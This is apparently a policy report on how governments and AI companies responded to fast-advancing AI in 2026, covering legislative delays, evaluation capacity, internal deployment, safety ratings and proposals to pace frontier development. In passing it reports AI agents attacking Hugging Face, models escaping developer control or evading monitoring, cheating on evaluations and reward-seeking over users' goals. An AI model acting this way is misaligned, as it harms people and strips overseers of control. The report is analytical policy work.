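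Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't describe office work. But a few months of data from one company is weak evidence for a slower long-term trend, particularly if researchers gave the agents harder work as they improved. The benchmark may also be the better guide for a government worried about cyberattacks, because breaking into a system is closer to a well-specified task than most research is.

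### How long governments take

The table shows the number of months from the first formal proposal to the law, and from the law to the date its main duties apply. For the executive order, the count starts with news reports of the plan in early May 2026, and the last stage ends with the framework for access to models. A dash means no figure.

| Measure | Proposed | Proposal to law | Law to effect |
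|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | 9 months | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | 9 months | 12 months |
| Illinois SB 315, first parts | – | – | 6 months |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits | – | – | 18 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | 39 months | 12 months |
| EU AI Act, fines for those duties | April 2021 | 39 months | 24 months |
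| US Executive Order 14409 | May 2026 | 1 month | 2 months |

Some of these figures understate how long legislation took. SB 53 was California's second attempt, and its first binding duty took effect 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but its text was not final until three months later.

The length of the EU's legislative process makes its response look worse than it was. The Commission's 2021 proposal was mainly about particular uses of AI and largely missed general-purpose models. The long negotiations gave legislators time to add duties for those models.

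### What a delay costs

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, a delay of L months multiplies it by:

2^(L / d)

Over Illinois's 18-month wait for audits, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(18/8), or about 4.8, if it doubles every eight months, and by 2^(18/4), or about 23, if it doubles every four months. Halving the doubling time squares the factor, so even a modest error in estimating it matters a great deal over a long delay.

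If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 during SB 53's three-month delay, 8 during New York's twelve-month delay and 64 during the EU's two years before fines. With an eight-month doubling time, the factors are 1.3, 2.8 and 8. At the four-month rate, only SB 53 and the executive order take effect before task length doubles.

The formula assumes that growth continues at a steady rate, which is uncertain over two years. It also measures only ability. Risk also depends on safeguards, who has access and how well defenders have prepared, so handling tasks 23 times as long does not make a model 23 times as dangerous. Risk can also rise more suddenly than the formula implies, because an attacker gains far more from a model that takes over a network than from one that gets stuck halfway.

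A law that takes effect late can still be up to date. A duty to assess a model's dangers applies to whatever model the developer has in 2028, including one that legislators did not foresee. Fixed details, such as a compute threshold or a list of reportable incidents, are much more likely to become outdated. Companies also prepare early, as OpenAI did when it published a framework for the Illinois bill before the governor had signed it.

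The main problem with waiting is that people are unprotected in the meantime. In Illinois, the delay matters most for audits, because California already has binding frameworks but no audits. Open-weight models make waiting riskier. AISI estimated in July that they were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, so by the time an 18-month delay ends, anyone may be able to download a model as capable as the ones that worried legislators when they voted.

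### Thirty days and the next release

Executive Order 14409 limits government access to 30 days, while OpenAI's releases in 2026 came roughly two to three months apart. The company released GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June and GPT-6 Astra in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 18 November. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only three weeks apart.

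A 30-day review takes up a large part of the time between one model and the next, but reviews can overlap. If three developers each submit a model every 60 days, the government will be reviewing 1.5 models at a time on average, which a well-staffed agency can manage. METR says the roughly 1,000 test runs in one of its evaluations should in theory take about a day, but the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to check for cheating.

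A 30-day review will still be fairly current when it ends, since the length of tasks that models can complete grows only about 19% in that time even if it doubles every four months. Building the tests is a bigger problem. AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy network, long enough for task length to grow to about 2.4 times its starting value at that rate, and two models solved the network within the year. There is also little time to fix any problems the tests find. AISI finished its Zero Energy tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, five days before OpenAI released the model.

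### Staff and money

METR has about 30 people, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It relies on donations and accepts free computing credits from AI companies, but no payment. The EU's AI Office has around 125 staff, though many of them work on other things.

By October, OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher every day. At that rate, a group of METR's size would get about 170 working days of agent work daily.

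The median OpenAI researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, one researcher would use $600,000 worth in a year of 250 working days, and 30 researchers would use $18 million worth. By comparison, UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, had £27 million in total when it announced its first 60 projects in February 2026.

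Running a test is cheap by comparison. AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median price, less than that researcher's AI use cost in one day. The institutes mainly lack skilled people, whom developers can pay far more than governments usually do. The institutes can use agents too, but a person still has to decide whether a suspicious result is real.

### Models in use before release

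Duties that begin when a model is released don't cover a company's internal use of it before then, and a company will naturally use its best model to help build the next one.

AI developers can finish training a new model before an outside assessment ends. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At least one of them was finished during METR's 11-week assessment. METR was told that AI mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers and rarely did research on its own, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

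California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use come closest to covering this period. But if a model finished training in July, the company could use it to help train another model before a summary arrived at the end of September.

The EU's AI Office can receive notice of a large training run before the model exists, but the full risk report is due around release. In the United States, developers can choose whether to consult the federal government during development.

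A developer's own assessment can also fall behind. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But METR thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The review came out almost four months after 15 July, about one doubling time at the faster rate.

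Rules that apply when a model is released still help limit misuse, since outsiders need access to a model to misuse it. They do little about a model that escapes its developer's control during testing, or one that speeds up the development of a more dangerous successor.

### Where governments moved quickly

Governments can act within days or weeks when they already have the power. The US government imposed and lifted its export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 18 days. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining the power to fine developers. China required companies to register certain AI exports starting the day it announced the rule.

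Testing can be quick too. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. Executive Order 14409 also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate fixes for software flaws.

Most of these actions needed no new law, and officials can undo them as quickly as they took them. President Biden's 2023 reporting order lasted less than 15 months, which is shorter than the wait for Illinois's first audits.

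California's SB 53 is the best example of a binding law taking effect quickly, since it came into force three months after the governor signed it. Large developers could comply quickly because most already had the documents it requires. Illinois gave companies longer to prepare for audits, which require them to find independent reviewers when few exist.

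## Arguments that the measures are inadequate, and the replies

Critics argue that governments move too slowly, that most cannot act on what they learn, that developers decide what gets measured, that duties begin too late, and that a single developer outside the rules can make those rules ineffective. Other critics think governments restrict models too much and should prepare society for them instead.

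### Knowing about a danger but lacking the power to stop it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published in June 2026, two days before the US export order against his own company. Anthropic had supported disclosure laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take. Amodei thinks Mythos Preview ended that uncertainty, at least for cyberattacks, and that governments should now be able to block a release. The reasoning goes like this:

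1. Tests and disclosures can show a government that a model is dangerous.
2. That knowledge protects people only if someone then fixes, delays or withdraws the model.
3. Waiting costs the developer money and may let a competitor get ahead.
4. Most governments cannot make the developer wait.

*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, goes further and claims that no legal power to halt a frontier model exists in the United States. The export order shows that this claim is too strong, but a court might not uphold the power behind the order.

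The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without the usual public rule-making. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would extend export law to remote access, which suggests the law does not already cover it.

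The department could reply that foreign users might copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export rules let companies share a program's machine-readable code with foreign nationals in the United States, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct the source code from it. The mere possibility of copying therefore seems a weak reason to treat access as an export. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the order a week later.

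The best reply to Amodei is that governments can change a release without the formal power to block it. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners because the White House asked, and it strengthened GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI broke through them. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public without being ordered to.

But informal pressure seems to work best with a legal threat behind it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says officials first asked Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable 5 or withdraw the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic disputes how serious the flaw was. If Sacks is right, officials succeeded only after they issued an order. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a government request, having seen what had happened to Anthropic.

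Governments can also pressure AI companies through contracts, but officials do not always use them to make models safer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Lawsuits give developers a reason to prevent harm to individual users. Families of people who died by suicide have sued OpenAI and Google over their chatbots' alleged role in the deaths. The threat of a lawsuit is less effective at preventing a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

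Suppose a release would earn a developer $20 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its owners can lose at most that amount, so their expected loss is only $10 billion. The owners would therefore profit on average from the release, while other people would bear the remaining $40 billion of expected damage.

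Governments without blocking powers still have some influence, but they depend on the developer's cooperation. Amodei's argument is strongest when a developer refuses to cooperate, which may also be when the danger is greatest.

### Developers choose what to measure

A safety report covers only what the developer looked for. The developer usually picks the tests, decides how much effort to put into them and writes the summary. A bad result can delay a valuable product, so the developer has a reason not to test too thoroughly.

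Two companies might both report "no evidence" that a model helps novices make a pathogen, even though one ran a six-month laboratory trial with 200 people and the other asked the model 20 questions. Both reports would be true, but only the result of the laboratory trial should reassure anyone.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) fault the California and New York laws for asking for summaries of risk from internal use but not the underlying test data, and for including no independent way to verify what companies report. The Federation of American Scientists objects to the National Security Agency's double role in federal testing for much the same reason.

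Defenders reply that a law can give other people the means and motive to check developers' claims. Illinois will require outside audits, California protects some whistleblowers, and a developer that lies about catastrophic risk can face a penalty. California will also soon begin to approve and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Outsiders can use even a company's own description of its practices, as the Midas Project did when it based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's published framework.

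These checks are better at catching false statements than omitted tests. Their value also depends on who pays for them. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked bill, which Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers, that would have let developers pay the evaluators who check their models. It would also have overridden state disclosure laws and made it so hard to block a model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

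### An independent rating of nine companies

Outside ratings offer another check on what developers say about themselves. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

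| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

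The industry's weakest area was "existential safety", meaning a company's plans and research for preventing advanced AI from threatening humanity's survival. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit, which is direct evidence against relying on voluntary promises. The evidence on disclosure laws was better, as several companies published or expanded safety frameworks while American and European deadlines approached. But some of those frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

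The exact grades matter less than the general picture. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The four companies that ignored the survey came last. They may take fewer precautions, or outsiders may know less about them, since the grades rest largely on public information, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

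Mistral said the index did not suit a developer of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for indicators that assume the developer controls access to its model, but a whistleblower policy is just as relevant to an open developer. The institute also campaigns on AI risk and keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. SaferAI used a different method in 2025 and also ranked Anthropic first with a low mark, which makes the main finding more credible.

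### Duties that start too late

Kwon and Casper argue that laws modelled on product safety apply too late. Such laws are written as if people face risk only after a company has finished developing a product and sold it. AI developers use new models inside the company first, often with fewer safeguards and more access than any customer gets. An internal model may be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other models. Internal use also produces no customer complaints or press reviews that might alert a regulator.

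Other dangerous industries face scrutiny earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing a drug on people.

The strongest reply is that some legal duties already apply before an AI model is released. California, for example, requires quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper note that the EU AI Act covers systems a company puts into service for its "own use" and exempts only those it developed solely for scientific research.

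Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models used internally or models still in testing. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks both generally fall outside it, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats internal use as an open question. Developers can use that uncertainty to delay a regulator even if they eventually lose the argument.

The measures are also poorly suited to internal models, which change continuously. If a company adjusts its best model every week, each quarterly summary it sends California covers about 13 versions. Neither California nor New York specifies which changes require an earlier update. Under the EU Code of Practice, the developer decides whether a change is important enough for a new assessment.

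Current law covers some internal use, but it gives regulators little chance to learn of a problem while the company can still easily prevent it.

### A single developer outside the rules

A dangerous ability can spread even if nearly every developer acts responsibly:

1. An attacker needs only one model that is good enough.
2. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.
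3. Some strong developers release open models, and the White House framework reportedly does not cover these.

People disagree about whether to restrict access to powerful AI models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that permanently blocking American models would be futile because Chinese developers would soon release something similar.

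The reply is that only a few companies lead, and governments can reach most of them. In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months. Epoch AI's May estimate of the gap in general ability was four months.

AISI calls this gap preparation time for defenders. If a bank receives a new model one month before its public release, and open models catch up six months after the release, the bank has seven months to find and fix its own weaknesses. A rule that only delays the spread of a dangerous ability can still prevent a lot of harm, provided defenders use the time.

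The delay is less useful for hospitals and small utilities that repair their systems slowly. Open models also cost much less to run, which makes attacks cheaper once these models catch up.

Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its methods in a week.

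The argument about outsiders concerns misuse. Rules for the leading developers are still useful, because if the most capable model escapes its developer's control, that company's safeguards matter most.

### The risk of regulating before the evidence exists

Opponents of stricter rules argue that lawmakers may misjudge the danger and that a bad rule can last for years, which is one half of the "evidence dilemma". Ziosi and colleagues answer that lawmakers should start with laws like SB 53, which make companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules.

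*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that governments should not resort to emergency restrictions whenever a powerful technology appears. It cites the 1990s, when the US federal government restricted exports of encryption software and wanted guaranteed access to private communications. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

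Amodei accepts that the same caution was right for AI until recently, but he thinks the evidence for binding rules now exists. That evidence is strong for cyberattacks but weaker for biological weapons and serious loss of control, and Amodei himself writes only that those risks "may" follow.

The danger of waiting for proof also depends on the type of harm. A government can wait for several small cyberattacks and learn from them, but an engineered pandemic would do too much damage for that approach to be sensible. The evidence dilemma is therefore a good reason to make rules easy to change, but a weaker reason to have no rules for the worst risks.

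### Preparing society instead of restricting models

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society but think people and organisations will set the pace. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they want it to become central.

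There is good evidence that organisations often adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make careful organisations wait before adopting AI.

But an attacker does not need a hospital's approval to use a new model, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, so they make a different argument about misuse. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no input that governments can restrict as easily, since the main techniques are well known and competitors catch up within months. Keeping dangerous models scarce would require ever stricter controls, and a cheaper training method could still defeat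 those controls.

Resilience works whatever model the attacker uses. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend:

- using AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies;
- paying security experts to report flaws in more than just technology companies' products;
- screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials.

One reply to the worry that AI will help cyberattackers is that automated tools have for years been much better than people at finding some software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became a core part of cyber defence. Defenders also know their own systems better than attackers do.

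The weakness of this plan is that defenders are organisations, so slow organisational change hurts them more than it hurts attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American governments have been bad at funding and coordinating this work. Resilience also protects less well against a model that acts inside its developer's own systems, where DNA screening and better hospital security would not help.

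Resilience and control are less opposed than they often seem in the debate. Kapoor and Narayanan think voluntary testing before release could help by giving defenders more time. They object mainly to licences, bans on open models and other lasting restrictions. A government could both fund hospital security and test new models, but its money and attention are limited. So far, governments have found it easier to put demands on a few AI companies than to repair thousands of weak systems.

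### Costs for small firms and power for officials

Safety rules can protect large companies from competition. A $5 million audit, for example, would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 1% of that revenue, but a company with $50 billion only 0.01%. US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for new rules and exemptions from competition law, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its lead.

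It is reasonable to suspect a company's motives when it warns about AI risk, but self-interest does not make the warning false. SB 53 also limits the burden on smaller developers by reserving its heaviest duties for large ones. The cost argument is strongest against rules that apply equally to everyone or that depend on private access to officials.

The danger of political abuse is harder to fix. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government told Anthropic in June that it could reimpose the export controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has said the administration would probably use such controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that a president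 could use this power to punish a developer for a model's political opinions.

Cato also claims that an affected company has no way to challenge the decision in court. That is overstated, since one of Anthropic's customers did sue. But Anthropic had only a few hours to shut down its models, and a lawsuit takes much longer than that.

Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, thinks even a properly enacted licensing system would concentrate too much power in one agency. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he doubts that one body could understand every risk from such a general technology or resist political pressure. He also rejects leaving AI unregulated, and wants private organisations to do much of the work of checking developers' safety claims.

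Refusing to give governments any power would leave the final decision with the companies. Amodei would limit any government blocking power to four named risks, with outside assessment and protection against favouritism. Those limits would answer much of Cato's complaint about the June order, which had no published standard, but they would not satisfy Ball, who objects to the concentration of power itself.

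### Facts, forecasts and values

More evidence could settle some of these disputes but not others. A court could decide whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. The table sorts the other main disagreements.

| Question | Mainly about | What could help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the flaw in Fable 5 create a serious new danger? | Facts | The government's evidence and an independent test |
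| Do developers follow their own safety frameworks? | Facts | Audits with access to internal records |
| How long will open models take to match today's best closed models? | Forecasts | Repeated tests of both |
| Will defenders fix their systems before attackers get better tools? | Forecasts | Records of attacks and repair times |
| Will AI soon carry out AI research by itself? | Forecasts | Tests on long, open-ended research projects |
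| How much risk is acceptable in return for AI's benefits? | Values | Public debate and elections |
| Is it worse to trust companies or governments with too much power? | Values | Public debate and elections |

Informed people disagree widely about the forecast for AI research. Amodei thinks AI could match "a country of geniuses" within a year or two if current trends continue. Kapoor and colleagues also expect rapid progress, but see a growing gap between tasks a computer can check and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers AI agents wrote.

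The dispute between control and resilience depends heavily on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Blocking a closed model would achieve very little if open models caught up within two weeks, but if the lag grew to three years, Kapoor and Narayanan would lose one of their best arguments against restrictions. At four to seven months, both sides have a reasonable case, and the choice depends more on how much freedom people would give up for a few months of preparation.

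## Proposals for stronger government powers

By early December 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were asking for limits on their industry, and some members of Congress wanted to ban certain kinds of AI. None of these proposals had become law. They differed mainly over whether a government agency, the AI companies jointly, or Congress should decide that a model is too dangerous to build.

### How the calls for a slowdown began

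Calls for stronger government powers grew louder after OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training. He later said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

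A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, according to SmarterX.

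The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but it does not ask for a slowdown itself. The companies need these tools because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better commercially by carrying on while its rivals slowed down, and none can see what the others are doing.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could go wrong. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is a personal forecast, and he offered no calculation to support it.

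Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling advanced AI. Researchers now have plenty to study, and he thinks they could make good use of an extra year or two. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

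Representative Ro Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for developers. Representative Ted Lieu asked whether Anthropic would certify that it could turn off its models, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

### Amodei's five rules

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The table sets out his five rules, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarise.

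| Rule | When it applies | What the developer must do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before the company trains, internally uses or releases a new frontier model | Assess the risks and disclose serious incidents | Receive sensitive details that the company does not publish |
| Testing and audits | While the company develops and releases frontier models | Let an agency or licensed outsiders test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks | Block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable |
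| Embedded evaluators | Continuously | Give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's | Supply or license the evaluators |
| Waiting period | After the company trains a significantly more capable model | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models | Lengthen the wait |
| Capability thresholds | When a model reaches a set level of capability | Meet the safety and security standards for that level | Block training or use until the company meets them |

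The waiting period is meant to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly improves its own design and training without human involvement. It gives researchers time to study a new model before it is used to develop the next one. With a 90-day wait, a company that finished training a model on 1 March could not use it to improve a successor until 30 May. The company could still use its previous model for that work, and could probably use the new one for safety research.

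The rule requires a wait only for a "significantly" more capable model, so a company that makes a small improvement every few weeks might never have to wait, even though the improvements add up to a large one.

The power to block models in Amodei's November outline goes well beyond what Anthropic had suggested to Congress a few weeks earlier. The company's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have allowed blocking only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Under the outline, an agency could block a model for lacking the required safeguards, without showing that it posed an imminent danger.

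Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said Anthropic's draft bill did not include everything the company wanted, and that some of the ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that lawmakers treat a draft bill as its sponsor's request, so a weak draft is a bad starting point.

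Amodei also dropped the draft's plan to override state disclosure laws. He now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies that follow the rules could still face lawsuits if their carelessness causes harm.

### Who would gain from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs but companies making small custom models cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

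Sacks also objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations because it is about one-hundredth of what the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). But a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of them used fewer operations than that in training, and many used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

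The thresholds in California, New York and Illinois would therefore miss most of the year's models from a leading developer. A low threshold combined with a revenue test, which California already uses for its heaviest duties, could cover those models while exempting small companies.

Anthropic has a commercial interest. Its shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei published the outline, and a reputation for safety may help it win customers and investors. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would most hinder whichever company was ahead.

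Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

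Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date. It accepts that the company probably postponed something, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough for training to begin.

This is a good argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators, who could see the training schedule directly. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators such access, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that a law could stop an unwilling company from writing a risk report that meets the requirements but reveals very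 little.

### Slowing down without losing to China

An American law would bind only companies within the reach of American courts, so Chinese developers could carry on. Amodei accepts that this limits how far the United States can slow down. If American companies were seven months ahead and halved their speed while their Chinese rivals kept going at the old American speed, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and be gone after 14 months.

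Amodei proposes keeping the lead as large as possible. He wants Congress to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres and make it harder for rivals to distil American models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). These measures would also help Anthropic commercially, since cheap Chinese models compete with its own.

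In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian sees a deeper problem with this plan. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. American models have stayed ahead on the main tests, yet people there keep describing China as about to catch up. If no lead ever feels safe, lawmakers can always put off rules until the country is further ahead.

### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity measure

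Hours after Amodei published his outline, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how far AI can exceed human ability, with the limits rising as safety techniques improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI thinks the main test for passing the first limit should be whether people can still monitor what the model does.

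OpenAI wants to set the limits using perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing between at each step, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4.

Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, known as loss. Lower is better for both. Loss has an advantage over a compute threshold because it also falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train a model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who preferred loss to computation alone for that reason.

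Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of a shared measure and published Anthropic's figures. But he explained that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for completing tasks well, which can make it much more capable without changing its perplexity. The table compares four OpenAI models, using figures reported by IT之家. The capability score combines results from many tests.

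| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. If they could not extend the first stage of training, they would probably rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what users want. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies.

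Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but the figures support him on the central point. They weaken OpenAI's proposal less, because it never suggested using perplexity alone. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Enforcement is a bigger weakness. OpenAI did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen if a company exceeded it. Its published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Governments have no specific role in the plan, although Amodei warned in September that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

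### Bans on superintelligence and self-improving AI

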